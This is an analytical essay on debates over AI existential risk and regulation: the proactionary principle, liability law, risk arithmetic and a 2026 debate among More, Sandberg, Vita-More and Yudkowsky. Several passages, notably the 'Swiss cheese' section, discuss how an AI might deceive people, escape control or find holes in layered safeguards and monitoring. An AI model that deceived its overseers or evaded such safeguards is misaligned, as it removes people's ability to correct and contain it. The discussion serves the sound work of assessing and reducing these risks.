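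Bailey reassured his readers that GPT-4 could reason only when somebody prompted it. That reassurance no longer holds, because developers have since built agents that carry out long tasks with little prompting. His argument about learning depends instead on each new system being a fairly small step from the last and on people being able to survive its mistakes.

### "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity"

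In the June essay, More wanted people who feared superintelligence to think about what they might gain from it. According to Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, More argued that life could become much better than anyone has imagined if pessimism doesn't prevent it. This argument follows from the third component of his principle, on forgone benefits.

More also saw several obstacles to an AI catastrophe. He had argued in the first essay that a single all-powerful system was unlikely, because there would probably be many AIs with conflicting goals. He also used the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that even a superintelligence might have a reason to cooperate with people. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Similarly, a machine that is better than people at everything could gain by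 trading with them.

The argument from comparative advantage works as long as the machine respects people's property. If the surgeon could take the food, home and office her secretary needs and use them to earn more than his work is worth to her, comparative advantage would give her no reason to hold back, and morals or the law would have to stop her. Rivalry between machines is a better safeguard, but it protects people only if some of the powerful machines are on their side. More recognised that people might have no comparative advantage and did not base his case on it.

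More's main target was government regulation. Wood quotes him as saying that regulators who follow the precautionary principle treat innovations as "guilty until proven innocent" and forbid the trial and error through which people learn. The most prominent proposal for regulating AI at the time came from the industry. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #12*, a weekly review of AI news, that Altman had called for national and international rules at a Senate hearing, including revocable licences for sufficiently capable models.

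More wrote in his comment on Wood's blog that he particularly wanted to avoid a central "Department of AI". He gave the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example of harmful regulation and recommended the economist Gordon Tullock's work on how government agencies behave. The usual argument is that officials block too much because they are blamed if they approve something that kills people, while hardly anyone notices if they block something that would have saved lives. More also expected regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

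An agency that fears blame tends to be too strict, while a captured one tends to be lenient, at least towards the companies that captured it. Both problems can occur together if large firms welcome strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. But someone worried about extinction will object more to leniency towards the largest developers than to strictness towards the rest, so capture is also a reason to want a more independent agency.

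As alternatives, More proposed holding both the creators and the users of AI accountable through existing liability law, including product recalls, and through common law remedies, property and contract law, and insurance. In 2010, he had made a similar distinction between halting a technology and making it safer when discussing a patient's death in a gene therapy trial in 1999. In his view, the Food and Drug Administration set the whole field back by years, when it could have demanded better informed consent or further safeguards and let the research continue.

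### Stopping, rushing and steering

Wood first objected that More offered only two choices, to stop advanced AI out of fear or to pursue its benefits as fast as possible. He compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley across a dangerous river. They can turn back or plunge in, but they can also look for a safer crossing or build a bridge. Wood called this third choice responsible development and thought it the most likely to get people to the valley.

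More denied ever offering this choice. He pointed out that the last part of his essay lists measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. If he had wanted speed regardless of the consequences, he wrote, he would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability, but he had done the opposite. He added that the proactionary principle begins with a presumption in favour of innovation, but "that is not saying that no one should do anything to be cautious".

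More has the stronger argument on this point. His answer also matters for whether restraint on AI conflicts with the proactionary principle, because he wrote the principle and accepts some measures that slow AI. He and Wood disagree about who should impose them and how strong they should be.

Wood's comparison leaves out that building a bridge takes time, and some of the travellers may be starving. It also matters whether the group can stay together. If one traveller starts to wade across and the river's predators then attack everyone, the others gain little from having waited. More's doubts about China and Russia concerned whether every country would wait.

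### Eight conditions and four routes

Wood's second objection was about probability. More had used a list by the blogger Rohit Krishnan, who modelled it on an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961 to think about civilisations on other planets. In the version that Wood quotes, a catastrophe requires an AI that

- has real intelligence
- has goals of its own
- can act in the world
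- escapes human control
- has no rivals of its kind
- has an alien morality
- can improve itself
- deceives people.

The ninth condition in Krishnan's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* is that the AI develops fast. He multiplied the probabilities and got a figure well below most other estimates.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if every condition is necessary and the conditions are independent, meaning that one being true makes the others neither more nor less likely. Eight conditions with a probability of 80% each then give 0.8^8, or about 17%. At 50% each, the result is about 0.4%, so a modest change in each guess makes the result about forty times smaller.

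Wood replied that people should add the probabilities instead, because there are many ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. Developers might configure it badly, criminals might hack it, or it might encounter a situation its makers never expected. He described four families of such failures. If each of four independent routes has a 5% chance of leading to disaster, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.95^4, or 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance of disaster. Adding the figures gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases where two routes both lead to disaster.

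Estimating the total risk requires both calculations, first multiplying the probabilities of the conditions within each route and then combining the results across routes. Wood's own argument requires some multiplication, since he wrote that a disaster would come from adverse developments in two or more of the factors he lists. The total can also be small even with several routes. Four independent routes, each with a 0.4% chance of leading to disaster, give a total chance of about 1.6%.

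Another weakness of More's list is that several of its conditions aren't necessary for every route to disaster. A criminal who takes over a powerful system can supply the bad intentions, so the AI doesn't need an alien morality. Several systems might do as much damage through their interactions as a single system without rivals. Krishnan mentioned the argument that multiple AIs would coordinate, but called it speculative.

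Dependence between the events can change the results even more than the number of routes. The table compares independent events with the extreme case in which either all of them happen or none do.

| | Independent | All or none |
|---|---|---|
| One route with eight conditions at 80% each | 17% | 80% |
| One route with eight conditions at 50% each | 0.4% | 50% |
| Four routes at 5% each | 18.5% | 5% |

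A single route becomes more dangerous if its conditions tend to occur together. But the total risk falls if the routes themselves tend to occur together, because several disasters then happen in the same possible worlds, leaving more worlds with none.

The true figure probably lies between the columns. In one example, AI has an even chance of becoming highly intelligent. If it does, each of the other seven conditions has a 90% chance of holding, because a very intelligent system is likely to be good at acting, deceiving and improving itself. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Every condition is then 50% likely overall, as in the second row, but the chance that all eight hold is 0.5 × 0.9^7, or about 24%. Multiplying the eight 50% figures as if the conditions were independent would understate that chance by a factor of about sixty.

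Krishnan acknowledged this problem, admitting that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1", but said his equation was about reasonably intelligent AI, not a machine with almost unlimited powers. He wasn't very worried about the error because he thought people would adjust each number with the others in mind. But to do that, they have to estimate how likely deception is in an AI that is already intelligent and out of control, which is harder than estimating how likely it is in general. He also wrote that listing the conditions had made him "vastly more sympathetic" to people who worry about AI.

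More conceded part of Wood's objection. He wrote that it made him reflect more than the other two had, and that he had been uneasy about multiplying. He had explained the method in his essay, then dropped it and presented his own list of obstacles to disaster. He agreed that Wood's approach "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks, but still thought his own was mostly suitable for the scenario of AI doom. He suggested that he and Wood were talking about different sets of risks.

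That distinction only partly resolves the problem, since extinction can also come about in more than one way. More's list of obstacles applies to a machine that breaks free and turns on people, but not to a group of people who cause extinction by using an obedient machine to design a virus.

The numbers matter because the seventh component of More's principle allows people to consider a restriction only if a severe harm is significantly probable. Most people would call 24% significant, and many would say the same of 17%. At 0.4%, a proposed restriction might fail More's test before anyone had compared the consequences. So if only one of two people assumes independence, they could disagree about whether the principle permits restraint even though they agree on every item in Krishnan's list.

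### Harm and ruin

Wood's third objection was that More described only the worst kind of regulation. Like Taleb and colleagues, Wood distinguished between local "harm", which people can learn from, and global "ruin". He wanted rules that take account of the difference.

More replied that none of Wood's closing suggestions conflicted with his own. That is true, but Wood had asked for very little. He wanted people to investigate how AI might fail catastrophically, study where past regulation had succeeded or failed, and focus on the unprecedented aspects of AI. All of this is research, and More's principle has always allowed research into risks.

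More said that a proper answer to the claim that regulation "needn't be like that" would take a longer discussion. He repeated that real agencies have bad incentives, whatever their founders intend. This is a good reply to someone who assumes that wise regulators will be available, and Wood did not explain how to design an agency that would resist capture. But More didn't say what should replace trial and error when the first serious error would leave no chance to try again. His reply concerns the quality of regulators, and Wood's question would remain even if every regulator were incompetent.

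Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argued that the two principles are compatible guides for AI if people use the weak form of each, which requires them to fully consider the harm of wrongly blocking an innovation. More and Wood are close to this position on ordinary AI risks. The position is less helpful for risks of ruin, where they would have to agree on how large a loss to accept to avoid a small chance of losing everything.

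### What liability can deter

More relied mainly on liability, which suits his principle very well for many AI harms. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* illustrates this with a steam railway whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. If the railway has to pay for the crops, it can fit a device to catch the sparks, or keep paying if the device costs more than the fires. Nobody has to ban trains or ask an official for permission to run them.

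The law makes this harder for AI than for trains. Under American negligence law, the injured person has to show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. The legal website Lawfare describes the standard of proof as more than 50% likely. Courts also interpret carelessness narrowly. The magazine Noema gives the example of a driver in a large car who runs over a pedestrian. A court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a big car. Similarly, a court might examine how carefully a company tested its model without considering whether anyone should have built it.

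Product liability avoids some of these problems because it focuses on defects in the product, which are often easier to examine than the developer's conduct. But the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says that developers deny these laws apply to them and that courts are unsure whether AI models are products. The institute has drafted model legislation for American states to settle the matter. More and the institute, which published the pause letter, therefore want much the same remedy, although More offered it as an alternative to a pause.

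Some AI companies are less willing to accept liability. California's legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state's attorney general sue over certain disasters. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* recounts that companies compared themselves to the inventors of electrical wires and thought it absurd to be held responsible for what users did with a basic tool. More's position was stricter, since he wanted to hold creators accountable as well as users.

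Liability can also conflict with the kind of licensing Altman proposed. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* describes legal scholar Catherine Sharkey's work on medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the U.S. Supreme Court protected the makers of high-risk devices from most product liability claims if the devices had passed the full federal approval process. If AI licences had the same effect, a person injured by a system that an agency had licensed by mistake might lose the right to sue. Lawsuits also reveal information about dangers that appear only after approval. This is probably More's best argument against relying on a central regulator, though a licensing law could preserve the right to sue.

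The main difficulty is that an accident could do more harm than the developer can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion can spend $2 billion on a safeguard that halves the risk of an accident. If an accident has a 25% chance of happening and would cost $20 billion, the safeguard saves the developer an expected $2.5 billion in damages, so it is worth buying. If the accident would instead cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening, the safeguard prevents $50 billion of expected harm, twenty times as much. But the developer can lose only the $50 billion it has, so the safeguard saves it an expected $250 million, and a developer that cares only about money won't buy it.

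Insurance would help with moderately large accidents. An insurer that has to pay for them will estimate the risk itself, which is useful if the developer is too optimistic, and it can charge less to companies that take more care. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion. Insurers would limit the policy to an amount they could afford, and the developer would have little financial reason to prevent damage above that limit.

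Courts could partly solve this by charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident occurs. If a flaw has a 0.01% chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion. If the same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, a court could add $10 billion to the damages for that accident, and the developer would face the full expected cost while it could still pay. This works only if the minor accident comes first and judges can estimate how close it came to being much worse.

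No one could sue developers after an extinction, but they would die too, which ought to frighten them more than a lawsuit. That fear may still not make them careful enough. A founder who expects a fortune and accepts a 1% risk to her life imposes the same risk on eight billion other people, most of whom will never share the fortune. If she believes the risk is one in a million, neither the threat of a lawsuit nor the fear of death will slow her down.

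Product recall has a similar limit. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that thousands of people have already downloaded. Even on its own computers, the company needs a built-in way to shut the model down. SB 1047 would have required developers to have this ability, and such a rule has to apply before an accident. The rule could still be consistent with More's principle, because it is narrow and leaves developers free to build the model.

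### A singularity in surges

The case for learning from mistakes is much stronger if AI improves gradually. Many transhumanists expect a singularity, a point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer follow or predict events. More had long doubted this. *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him describing the idea as "a little bit too 'singular'". He thought "a series of surges" was more likely, and that each surge might slow down again.

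Long before he argued with Yudkowsky about regulation, More had also questioned whether human-level AI would immediately lead to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky responded in *Singularity Analysis*, an early web page, by analysing a particular design for a "seed AI", a program meant to improve itself.

More returned to the subject in 2025 in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, publishing "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" on 22 June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" on 24 August. In the first, he argued that economic and social obstacles would slow the practical effects of AI. Firms took a long time to reorganise around electricity and personal computers, and they would have to reorganise for AI too. People may distrust the new systems, and countries will regulate them differently. He also thought that going beyond human intelligence would require a better understanding of intelligence, because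 faster processing does not by itself solve harder problems.

Most of these brakes affect how quickly people adopt AI, so they give good reason to doubt that it will transform the economy overnight, but less reason to feel safe. A bank may need ten years to reorganise its offices around AI, but a system that escapes from a laboratory could cause harm before then. More's last argument is more relevant to safety because it concerns how quickly AI itself improves. One of the brakes also conflicts with the rest of his case, because he expects regulation to slow AI down but would like to prevent much of that regulation.

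A reader of the August essay thought growth should be speeding up if a singularity were near, but American productivity grew by 110% from 1950 to 1985 (about 2.1% a year) and only 79% from 1985 to 2020 (about 1.7% a year). A reply on More's newsletter, apparently by More himself, agreed that growth was not speeding up but added that many enthusiasts expect a sudden break, which past growth could not reveal. The figures are therefore evidence against a smooth acceleration, but not against the kind of jump that worries Yudkowsky.

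Another reader quoted a line in which More left open whether human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, and whether people could do anything to avoid one while keeping the accelerating progress. Asking the second question already involves thinking about how to steer AI, which is what Wood wanted.

Around November 2025, More published "From Trinity to the Singularity". In its opening, which appears on Reletter's page for *Extropic Thoughts*, he rejected two historical comparisons used to support a pause: the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He argued that both cases involved small, controllable systems and quantifiable risks, whereas AI is "global, diffuse, and inherently uncertain".

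He is right that these differences make a pause on AI harder to enforce, but they also make the danger harder to rule out. Physicists could show by calculation that the atmosphere would not ignite, but nobody can rule out the danger from superintelligence that way. Under More's burden of proof, a risk that nobody can quantify is a poor basis for a restriction. Wood would see the same uncertainty as a reason to look for a safer route before going ahead.

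## The January 2026 debate between More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky

More had argued about AI mostly in essays and comments. On 9 January 2026 he debated Yudkowsky directly, in an online discussion that Vita-More organised for the transhumanist association Humanity+. The fourth speaker was Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who has studied long-term risks at Oxford. In her invitation, *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) described the four as longtime friends. She presented More as the advocate of the proactionary principle and Yudkowsky as the advocate of a global halt.

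Ray Kurzweil opened the event, and the discussion had no moderator. Vita-More hosted but was not neutral, since her Human+ AI Project accuses Yudkowsky of relying on metaphors that "collapse possibility into inevitability".

Two written accounts report what the four said. The Mindplex writer places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp" and sometimes credits a view to unnamed "other participants". Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned summary that names the speakers more often.

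### From full steam ahead to a ban

Yudkowsky once wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalled his father saying that if modern rules had applied a century ago, the government would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered people who predicted famine and feared nuclear power. He came to see history as a fight between the engineers who raised living standards and the people who opposed vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines. When people said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he suspected they wanted either applause or a way to regulate it out of existence.

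He still held much of this view in 2008, when he cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying drugs that work. A reader objected that the first figure leaves out the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because they would never be approved. The objection is fair, but it supports having an approval process more than it supports a slow one.

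Yudkowsky's first doubts, in 1997 or 1998, were about nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts claimed that walls of diamond-like material would make it easy to defend against. He noticed that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon, and that programmers could not even secure computer networks. He realised for the first time that humanity might not survive. In January 1999 he told the Extropians' list that he saw no reason for "raving optimism", and More replied that Extropian optimism had never meant a future without dangers.

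At first the discovery changed little. Yudkowsky decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, much as Bostrom argued in 2002. He later observed that he had already been planning to do this and had just found a new reason.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the real change to late 2002. Yudkowsky looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw that, as far as they made sense at all, they would have been fatal. He had admitted that a fundamental mistake was possible, but only in the way a teenager without a seat belt admits that cars crash. He now understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", and that good intentions, excellent arguments for taking the risk, or more care than his rivals would not make a wrong design safe. He concluded that he could have saved himself only by refusing to proceed until he knew "positively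 that the ground is safe".

This puts the burden of proof on the developer and makes it heavier than most supporters of strong precaution do, since they usually ask for safety only up to some threshold. One reader asked whether the same reasoning could have delayed the water wheel, because there is always some chance that a technology leads to disaster. Yudkowsky can partly answer this, because he had examined particular designs and found the fault in them rather than reacting to a mere possibility. That justifies rejecting those designs, but he needs a further argument to reject all the others.

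In 2008 Yudkowsky still intended to build superintelligence, once he had worked out how to make it "Friendly", his term for an AI whose goals are good for people. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented that anyone who solved this problem before starting to build was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky answered that researchers have to stop thinking about their rivals before they can see what the problem requires. Legg replied that a small group working on a harder version of the problem would still probably lose the race, and so was unlikely to affect humanity's future. Yudkowsky's advice may be good for research, but Legg's objection stands, because one careful developer can't protect anyone from a careless one. An international ban would address the objection if governments could enforce it.

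### The creed of someone who can never really be hurt

Yudkowsky has discussed More's principle by name. When More posted his ten components to the mailing list on 8 November 2005, the programmer Hal Finney quickly replied that the principle was good policy but relied on forecasts that people make badly. As a toy example, he suggested letting regulators profit from the benefits of technologies they approve and making them pay for the harm. Yudkowsky joined the discussion of More's draft less than two hours later.

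He agreed with More about medicine. He wrote that about 55 million people died every year and humanity survived, so it made sense to accept some fatal side effects from drugs that save more lives. He expected that following the proactionary principle would now and then kill a few thousand people "loudly, visibly, in full public view", but thought that following the precautionary principle killed many more unnoticed.

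Yudkowsky rejected the principle for existential risks. He compared humanity to a person who doesn't age but can still die in an accident. Such a person will eventually die unless the dangerous period is short. Taleb and colleagues later made a similar argument about repeated risks of ruin. Yudkowsky wrote that people would not learn the attitude this requires from More's principle, because it was "the creed of someone who can never really be hurt".

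Yudkowsky also criticised cost-benefit analysis itself, which he thought people use partly to calm their fears and avoid blame. Anyone can complete a risk analysis by assigning numbers to things they don't know, but surviving may require knowledge that nobody has. He had written a long analysis of this kind himself before deciding that it would not have saved him. More could reply that people still have to choose, and will choose worse if they don't compare the options. That is true, but Yudkowsky was right that following a procedure carefully isn't evidence that the technology is safe.

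Yudkowsky still supports other technologies. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of his research institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the book's website, they support nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the enhancement of human intelligence, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test medicines. They think customers who understand an invention's dangers should decide for themselves whether to use it. They even applaud London's use of coal to industrialise, although the smoke gave many bystanders lung cancer.

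They may be more permissive about coal than More, whose 2013 rules would have required the factories to compensate the sick. They make an exception for AI because of what they call "scope": developers are gambling with the entire species, in a field they consider immature and with odds they consider awful. This clear statement of the AI exception closely follows Yudkowsky's 2005 message.

### Opaque systems and a thousand goals

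Yudkowsky's main argument concerned AI systems built as "black boxes". Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they understand only a little of how the numbers produce the result. More asked whether the danger came from current language models in particular. Yudkowsky said that any superintelligence built as a black box would lead to similar problems, and that people would need very different, transparent technology to have any chance of a good result. Stellar Moments reports that he was pessimistic even about that prospect, because he had watched how developers handled opaque systems.

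Some researchers try to interpret the numbers inside AI systems. Yudkowsky compared this to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter.

More found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories but not as proof. He asked why several AIs, trained differently and under different pressures, would all turn against people. He said they might make trade-offs, or stop when a result was good enough instead of pursuing a goal without limit. Yudkowsky replied that a system with a thousand objectives, "none of which is friendly to you", is as dangerous as a system with one. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many different things but won't give you a billion dollars.

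This reply shows that having many goals doesn't make a machine safe, but it doesn't establish the claim More was disputing, that none of those goals will be friendly. Developers try to train friendly goals into their systems, so Yudkowsky's case depends on his claim that nobody can tell whether they have succeeded, because a young AI that says the right things may not remain friendly to people once it is much more intelligent.

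More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence. He said they were running out of good training data and had produced nothing truly novel. This is the weakest part of his case, because it described the models of January 2026 and developers have improved them considerably since. Even if he was right, Yudkowsky's argument would apply to any opaque system that replaced them.

Sandberg offered a more hopeful comparison. Natural selection "optimises" only for passing on genes, yet humans escaped its control and came to care about music, friendship and much else. AI might similarly outgrow its original goals and become richer than its makers intended. But AI's makers are in the position of natural selection here, and humans now use contraception to avoid passing on their genes. The example may reassure someone who cares mainly about the successors, as Fuller might, but not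 someone who wants the makers to survive.

### How many layers of cheese

Sandberg accepted that nobody could prove a superintelligence safe, but he thought approximate safety might be enough. He recommended the "Swiss cheese" model from accident prevention, in which every layer of protection has holes, but a danger gets through only if the holes in all the layers line up. For AI, the layers might include training, tests before release, monitoring and limits on what the system can access.

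Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts to get past its safeguards, and each layer works independently of the others. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Number of layers | Each layer misses 10% of attempts | Each layer misses 50% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63% | Practically certain |
| 6 | 1% | Practically certain |
| 20 | Practically zero | 1% |

Two more layers make a very large difference in the first column, which is why the model works well in ordinary engineering. The second column is closer to what worries Yudkowsky. A more intelligent system will probably find more of the holes, so safeguards that contain today's AI systems may fail against later ones. It may also find one trick that defeats several layers at once, in which case the layers are no longer independent.

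Sandberg conceded that layered defences would eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could build enough layers. Yudkowsky answered that the title of his book was not "it might maybe possibly kill you". His answer restates the disagreement without resolving it, because layers that cut a risk from 10% to 1% are well worth having if those are the only options. But if people could avoid the risk by not building the machine, Sandberg also has to explain why they should accept the remaining 1%.

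Yudkowsky remembered from childhood Pournelle's warning that if you seal your pressure suit carelessly just once in space, you die. A reader of *Raised in Technophilia* replied that engineers should design suits that are hard to seal carelessly. This is Sandberg's approach in the dispute, and it is sensible for suits because engineers can test them in a vacuum chamber before anyone depends on them. Yudkowsky objects that people can't test a superintelligence safely in the same way.

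The layers also have to stop malicious users, whom Sandberg considered a more concrete near-term danger than superintelligence. According to Stellar Moments, he said that he had come close to making a biological weapon with the help of a language model, though he probably meant designing one, not doing laboratory work. Mindplex describes a related proposal for a "technological immune system", which would include vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI. These resemble the defensive technologies that Bostrom wanted to speed up and that More recommended for protection against dangerous viruses.

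### Living with disagreement

Vita-More objected to the idea that AI must share all of people's values. "We're all good people," she told the other three, but "we're not aligned." She wanted "bilateral alignment", in which people also give some weight to the preferences machines express, whether or not the machines are conscious. She argued that every relationship needs some slack, and that people stop trading with someone who takes every last dime.

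Friends can live with disagreement partly because none of them is powerful enough to ignore the rest. If one of the four could take everything the others owned without any risk, the others would have to rely on that person's goodwill. Yudkowsky wants people to make sure that a machine with that much power would have such goodwill before they build it. Vita-More's proposal is more convincing for weaker AI systems, because people still have something to offer them and can withdraw it. The proposal may also be morally right if the systems can suffer, but treating a machine well doesn't ensure that it will treat people well.

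Her criticism of Yudkowsky's certainty was more convincing. The Human+ AI Project points out that feedback, oversight and adaptive design shape real systems, and that the story of a machine turning everything into paper clips omits them. Nobody knows whether these will be enough for a superintelligence, but they make it harder to justify "everyone dies" as a firm prediction.

### The price of enforcement

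Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about someone who built AI despite an agreement against it. Yudkowsky imagined that the United States and China had agreed that nobody would build it, but North Korea built it anyway. The two powers, he said, would then destroy North Korea's data centres with conventional bombs, because they would be "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". Mindplex reports that he would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

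North Korea has nuclear weapons, so the war might become nuclear. Suppose the bombing has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, which is an expected five million deaths. These figures are invented. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the attack is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than one in 1,600. Yudkowsky would say that it easily does. Someone who thinks the data centres have a one in 100,000 chance of ending the world would expect the attack to save 80,000 lives and kill five million people.

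More's broader concern was that only a global authoritarian regime could really prevent the development of AI, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to freedom. A permanent world tyranny would count as an existential disaster on the usual definition, because humanity would lose most of its potential. But the treaty Yudkowsky described would control one technology and leave most of life alone. More needs to show that the treaty would have to grow into general control, and Sandberg provided the best evidence for this.

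Sandberg said that the dull technical documents of treaties influence governments more than outsiders realise, but he was more worried about monitoring. Enriching uranium requires a large, visible plant, while AI keeps getting more efficient and may eventually run on equipment that is easy to hide. Inspectors would have to watch a few hundred large data centres today, but might then have to watch offices and homes. Yudkowsky expects a similar problem in biology. Under his joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months, which suggests that the controls would have to become stricter every year.

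A failed ban could also make matters worse. In a separate four-hour discussion, which Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* introduces, Mark Miller of the Foresight Institute told Yudkowsky that a pause under a treaty would make a single dominant superintelligence more likely. Miller considers that the greatest danger. Presumably he expects that whoever broke the treaty, or ran a secret project exempt from it, would have no rivals. This argument is strongest against a treaty that most countries obey and one country can evade.

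### Enhancing human minds first

A ban alone doesn't end the dangerous period that Yudkowsky described in 2005, because someone could still break it decades later. He hopes that making people more intelligent will offer a way out. In December 2002 he had already written that he would like to see research organisations pursue human enhancement, if someone would provide at least $100 million a year and solve the legal problems with the Food and Drug Administration, which More could also have complained about.

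Sandberg has long supported whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. He described it as slow, messy and expensive, but expected the cost to fall as the AI industry makes computing cheaper. Yudkowsky was receptive, and imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" emulated people who would alter one member of the group, observe what changed, and continue only if the result was good. He thought they might eventually become intelligent enough to work out how to make AI safe.

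He trusted this route more because many humans "start out friendly", and because he thinks people can tell whether they have made a human smarter without making that person hostile. Mindplex describes him as sceptical about enhancement, which seems to conflict with this. He was probably sceptical about merging with AI, which Vita-More favoured, because a person who merges with a black box depends on something that nobody understands.

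Enhancement is safer in one important respect, because people know far more about human motives than about those of a new kind of machine. It still has serious problems. Some humans are unfriendly to begin with, and power changes others. An emulated mind could also copy itself thousands of times, and every copy might share the original's flaws. The hundred emulated people would need powerful computers, so a treaty that limited computing would need an exception for them, and inspectors would have to tell an emulated brain from a forbidden AI.

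The four nevertheless come closest to agreement on neurological augmentation. More has wanted it since the 1990s, and his principle would make anyone who wanted to forbid it justify the ban. Yudkowsky wants to speed up one technology while stopping another, a stricter version of Bostrom's differential technological development.

### The disputes that More's principle could settle

Yudkowsky said during the debate that the four had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". To the extent that he is right, no principle about innovation can settle the argument, because people can't use one to predict what a superintelligence will do. If More became convinced that the chance of extinction was 50%, the seventh component of his proactionary principle would allow him to consider a severe restriction.

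More's principle can improve the forecasts. It requires decision makers to disclose their methods and use disinterested experts, and someone could reasonably ask Yudkowsky for more of both. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. The 2008 essays support this, since he had once been just as sure that moving fast was right. His record is a good reason to discount his certainty. But if someone cut his estimate from nearly 100% to 10%, most people would still consider the risk significant.

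Finney wanted betting markets to improve such forecasts. They can't forecast extinction directly, because nobody who bet on it could collect the winnings, but people could bet on earlier events, such as whether a model will get past a particular safeguard within two years. If the forecasts still disagree, Yudkowsky loses under More's burden of proof and the developers lose under the rule Yudkowsky adopted in 2002, but neither rule makes the losing side's prediction less likely to be true.

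Engineers have to judge whether Sandberg's safeguards are good enough, but the third component of More's principle requires people to compare a ban with the best set of layered safeguards as well as with doing nothing. Yudkowsky usually compares a ban with what he called the "clown show" of current safety work. More's complaint that AI systems increasingly flatter their users gave Yudkowsky some support, because flattery is a much simpler fault than a hidden hostile goal.

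The principle is least helpful for judging whether people would survive the first serious failure. More's method of learning by acting assumes they would. One reader of *Raised in Technophilia* expected a nanotechnology accident to poison a water supply and kill several thousand people, after which governments would regulate the technology heavily. She thought AI was different, because people might trust it until it was too intelligent to stop. Yudkowsky returned to this problem in a May 2026 essay subtitled "Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

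More's principle is most useful on enforcement. It requires anyone who proposes a ban to consider the wars it might cause, the surveillance it would need and the treatments it would delay. The ban must also be the narrowest restriction that works and have a date for review. Yudkowsky could accept all of this and still want his treaty, but he would have to state the conditions under which governments could end it.

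Some of the disagreement is about values. More emphasised that everyone now alive is dying of old age and that AI might save them, while Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had grown up treasuring the future as "far more important than my own life". An old man with a year to live might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a chance of a cure, while his granddaughter might not. More's eighth component lets people make such trade-offs for themselves where feasible. It isn't feasible here, because either building superintelligence or banning it would impose one person's choice on the other.

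## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch superintelligence

In the January debate, More emphasised that everyone now alive is dying of old age. The next month, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighed that loss against the risk of extinction from AI. He calculated how large a risk people should accept, and how long they should wait for a safer machine, if what matters is how long and how well they themselves will live. For many settings of his models, they should accept a large risk and wait only a short time, which shocked some readers who knew him for his warnings about AI. The economics blog Marginal Revolution drew attention to the paper that month in a post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

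Responding to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom wrote that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive will die within decades. He therefore rejected the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, where a person who declines to play is safe. He compared it instead to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without surgery the danger grows every month. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, but might die first.

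The comparison to heart surgery is fair about the danger of doing nothing, but it is too generous to those who would launch superintelligence. A heart surgeon can tell the patient how many earlier patients died, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before. A launch would also put everyone at risk, whereas a patient decides only for himself.

### What Bostrom left out

The paper's subtitle is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Bostrom took a person-affecting view, which gives no weight to people who might be born later. He had counted future people in "Astronomical Waste", where he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. By "mundane" he meant that he would ignore stranger questions, such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds have moral status. He thought these questions were important but hard to handle.

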